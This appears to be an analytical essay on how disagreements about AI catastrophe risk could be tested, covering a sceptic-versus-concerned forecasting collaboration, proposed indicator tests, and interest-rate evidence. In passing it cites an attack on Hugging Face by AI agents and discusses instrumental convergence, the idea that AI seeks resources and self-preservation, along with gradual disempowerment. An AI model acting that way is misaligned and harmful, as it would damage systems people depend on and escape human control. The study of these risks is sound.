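| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk by 2030 | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.1%; 0.1% | −10.3% |

Neither group treated fast growth in the next few years as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. People disagreed about the effect of very fast growth later in the century. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI must be under control if the economy is growing at 15% a year, and others that AI powerful enough to produce such growth would be dangerous. A and B could therefore settle their dispute about growth without making any progress on risk.

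The last row reflects a lack of trust between the groups. Both groups expected to learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds, but the median sceptic expected to learn nothing if alignment researchers changed theirs.

Sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. Their disagreements were largely about the use and control of AI. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy such AI widely.

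#### How much weight the study can bear

The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Most forecasts were quick, and some changed after further thought. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour's work, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. The researchers also used the same formula as A and B to calculate what people would believe if a crux failed, and dropped 13 self-contradictory forecasts.

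They found that a single crux closes about 5% of the gap, but they did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together. Everything the world learns by 2030 could therefore close more of the gap than that.

The question's wording also caused trouble. One sceptic pointed out that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely" if a model showed all three dangerous abilities weakly. An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not settle the question either, unless an evaluator concluded that models had all three abilities.

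Some forecasts from that period already look poor. In the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics were drawn, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the 2023 project, the concerned group put the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 10%, and the sceptics put it at 20%. This year's proofs suggest that both were too low. The sceptics were closer, but neither group had expected such an event to change its view of the risk much.

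### What later work has added

Rosenberg and colleagues returned to the limits of adversarial collaboration in a 2025 journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The lack of belief change in their project is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they now understood when each side's theory worked. Forecasters could aim for a similar understanding, since two people who still disagree about 2045 may at least discover which link they disagree about.

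A survey suggests that unfamiliarity with ideas about AI risk explains more of the disagreement among AI experts in general than it did in the collaboration. Field (2025) questioned 111 people with a background in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and found two clusters of belief. Those in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control or switch off, and the others see it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Only 21% of all participants had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

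This doesn't prove that learning about the arguments makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to study them. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics had read the arguments and could repeat them, but were still unconvinced. The clusters do suggest why single cruxes have so little effect, since a person whose beliefs support one another can accept one unexpected result without giving up the rest.

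Researchers can also score forecasts on questions that no statistic can answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the members of its expert panel, LEAP, what share of the panel will later say that a given scenario best describes the world. It can then score their forecasts against the panel's eventual vote. The results are easy to misread as the probability of a scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented one result as a plain probability, then reworded it after criticism from readers. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer because they are sure that the panel will split 23 to 77, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose that scenario.

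Sarma and colleagues ask what evidence would resolve the main disputes about AGI. To learn whether current methods are enough, they would watch whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do well on unfamiliar problems, and not just on benchmarks. To judge how fast AI could improve itself, they would track the share of AI research done by AI. They suggest that if it exceeded 50%, forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions. But even a share that high might not mean that progress is speeding up, because laboratories might need more automation just to keep up the present pace. The best data are private, so the companies would have to share them with regulators or independent evaluators.

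### One test for each link

The tests below apply the method to each link in the chain. An asterisk marks a threshold or date that is newly proposed here rather than taken from a published source. The expectations in the last two columns are inferences from people's published views, and none of those people has agreed to the tests.

| Link | Measure | Threshold | Date | Who would expect yes | Who would expect no |
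|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success of AI agents on unseen software projects that take an engineer a month, with judges who don't know who did the work | 80%* | End of 2028* | People who extend METR's recent trend | Critics who think tidy tests say little about real work |
| Use | Share of American hospitals and banks where AI agents complete a core process without a person approving each case | 25%* | End of 2029* | Amodei, who thinks slow firms will adapt or lose to rivals | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades |
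| Growth | Average annual growth in American labour productivity, 2028–2030 | Above 4%* | First full estimate in 2031* | People who expect growth of 10% or more soon after powerful AI | Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues |
| Income | Labour's share of American output | Below 51%* | 2032* | People who expect AI to replace workers faster than new jobs appear | People who expect workers to move to new tasks at good pay |
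| Control | Share of large organisations that can switch off their AI without warning and meet their legal duties for a week | Below 50%* | 2032* | People who expect gradual disempowerment | People who expect regulation and management to keep delegation reversible |

The capability test distinguishes between two readings of METR's data, one in which the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months and one in which it doubles every seven. Models can now reportedly finish week-long tasks about half the time. If the length of task they can finish 80% of the time is a fifth as long, as it was for GPT-5, it is about eight hours. Reaching a 160-hour month would take a little over four doublings. Models would get there in spring 2028 and pass the test at the faster rate, but would get there in spring 2029 and fail at the slower one. The idea of using multi-week projects comes from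 Sarma and colleagues, who propose them as a trigger for governments to rethink their plans.

The income threshold comes from the survey, in which AI experts expected labour's share to fall from about 55% to 40% by 2050 if progress was rapid. A straight line between those points passes 51% in 2032. The fall could come late and suddenly, as it does in Restrepo's model when computing power is plentiful, so a "no" in 2032 would be weaker evidence than a "yes".

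The later tests work best as conditional forecasts. If hospitals and banks barely use AI agents, a stable labour share is not evidence for or against Amodei's view of how AI affects pay. He and someone who expects workers to adapt could agree to count the income result only if the use test is met.

Two of the measures don't exist yet. The Census Bureau could add the question about unsupervised agents to its existing survey of firms. The control test would require unannounced drills, perhaps modelled on the exercises banks run to prepare for losing their computer systems. A drill is better than asking managers whether they could cope, because people misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

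### What interest rates imply

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to agree on a question. Their essay *AGI and the EMH* argued that long-term interest rates already reflect people's expectations about the future. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, and even less if they expect to be dead. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return, so *real interest rates* (rates after inflation) should rise. Because rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years.

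The argument rests on a standard relationship in economics:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They preferred interest rates to share prices because faster growth raises both companies' future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so the overall effect on share prices is unclear.

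The views of A and B show how sensitive the test is. Suppose impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction. Consumption grows by 2% a year for 20 years, then either continues at 2% or grows by 30% a year for the next ten.

| Chance of explosive growth after 20 years | Implied real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5%, as B believes | 3.2% |
| 60%, as A believes | 5.8% |
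| 100% | 12.3% |

A market that shared A's view would thus pay only 2.6 percentage points more than one that shared B's. The gap is small because a bond is worth most to people in the future where they have not become rich, so that future has the most influence on its price even when it is the less likely one. A 20% chance of extinction over the 30 years would also add only about 0.7 points.

Ordinary economic events can easily hide differences of this size. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds was about −0.5% in late 2021 and about 2.5% in 2025, a larger rise than the gap between A and B. Inflation, central bank policy and government borrowing are more obvious explanations than changed expectations about AI. Borrowing to build data centres could also push rates up, even if the lenders expected ordinary growth. The test can count against the claim that investors in general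 are nearly certain of explosive growth soon, but it can't show whether they see a small chance of it or none.

The theory also treats the population as a single saver who shares in the growth. People who fear a permanent underclass have a reason to save more now, and if enough of them did, rates would fall. A trader who thinks the market is wrong may also struggle to correct it. Betting against long-term bonds pays only when other investors come to agree, which could take 20 years, and the winnings are worth nothing if everyone dies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that the trader can still gain by borrowing cheaply now.

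The most direct recent evidence is hard to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extinction and vast wealth had both become less likely. Few people in AI drew either conclusion from those releases. The study covers few releases, and other news also moves bond prices.

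Even a perfect reading of the market would show only what investors believe. Sarma and colleagues note that technology companies' heavy spending on AI implies the opposite forecast. They don't treat it as independent evidence, because the biggest spenders are often those who predict AGI soonest, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind.

### What resists testing

No test can settle some disputes, such as whether people should govern themselves even if an AI guardian would govern them better. A test can still help by showing two people that they disagree about values, so that they stop arguing over productivity figures.

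Predictions about the distant future can be tested in principle, but the results would come too late to be useful. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from political questions that resolve within two years. In one long-running competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts did better than simple historical averages on some questions over 25 years, though they did much less well than over short periods. Most of the questions that Rosenberg and colleagues asked resolve by the end of 2030, and the results may show which group understood the near future better, but it is unknown how far that skill would carry over to predictions about 2100.

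A disagreement could also look larger than it is because the two sides expect the danger at different times. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. No test this century could show that the sceptics were right about later centuries.

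Forecasts that change behaviour cause a different problem. If a warning about mass unemployment leads Congress to tax automation and the jobs survive, the warning will score badly even though it worked. Forecasters can partly solve this by adding a condition, such as "if Congress passes no new law on automation". But a condition is also evidence about what else has happened. Governments are more likely to pass strict AI laws after something has gone wrong, so a person may expect more harm in a world with strict laws without thinking that the laws cause it. Most participants in the collaboration seem to have answered this way, so their conditional forecasts can't show which policies they thought would help.

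In some futures, forecasts would be hard to score reliably. If AI produced goods that nobody could compare with today's, growth statistics might stop meaning much. An expert panel would be a poor judge if AI had shaped its members' opinions. Extinction is the extreme case, because people could only calculate a Brier score if it hadn't happened. If it hadn't, a forecaster who put the chance at 0.1% would score 0.000001 and one who put it at 20% would score 0.04. The first forecaster would therefore always get the better score, even if the true chance had been 20%.
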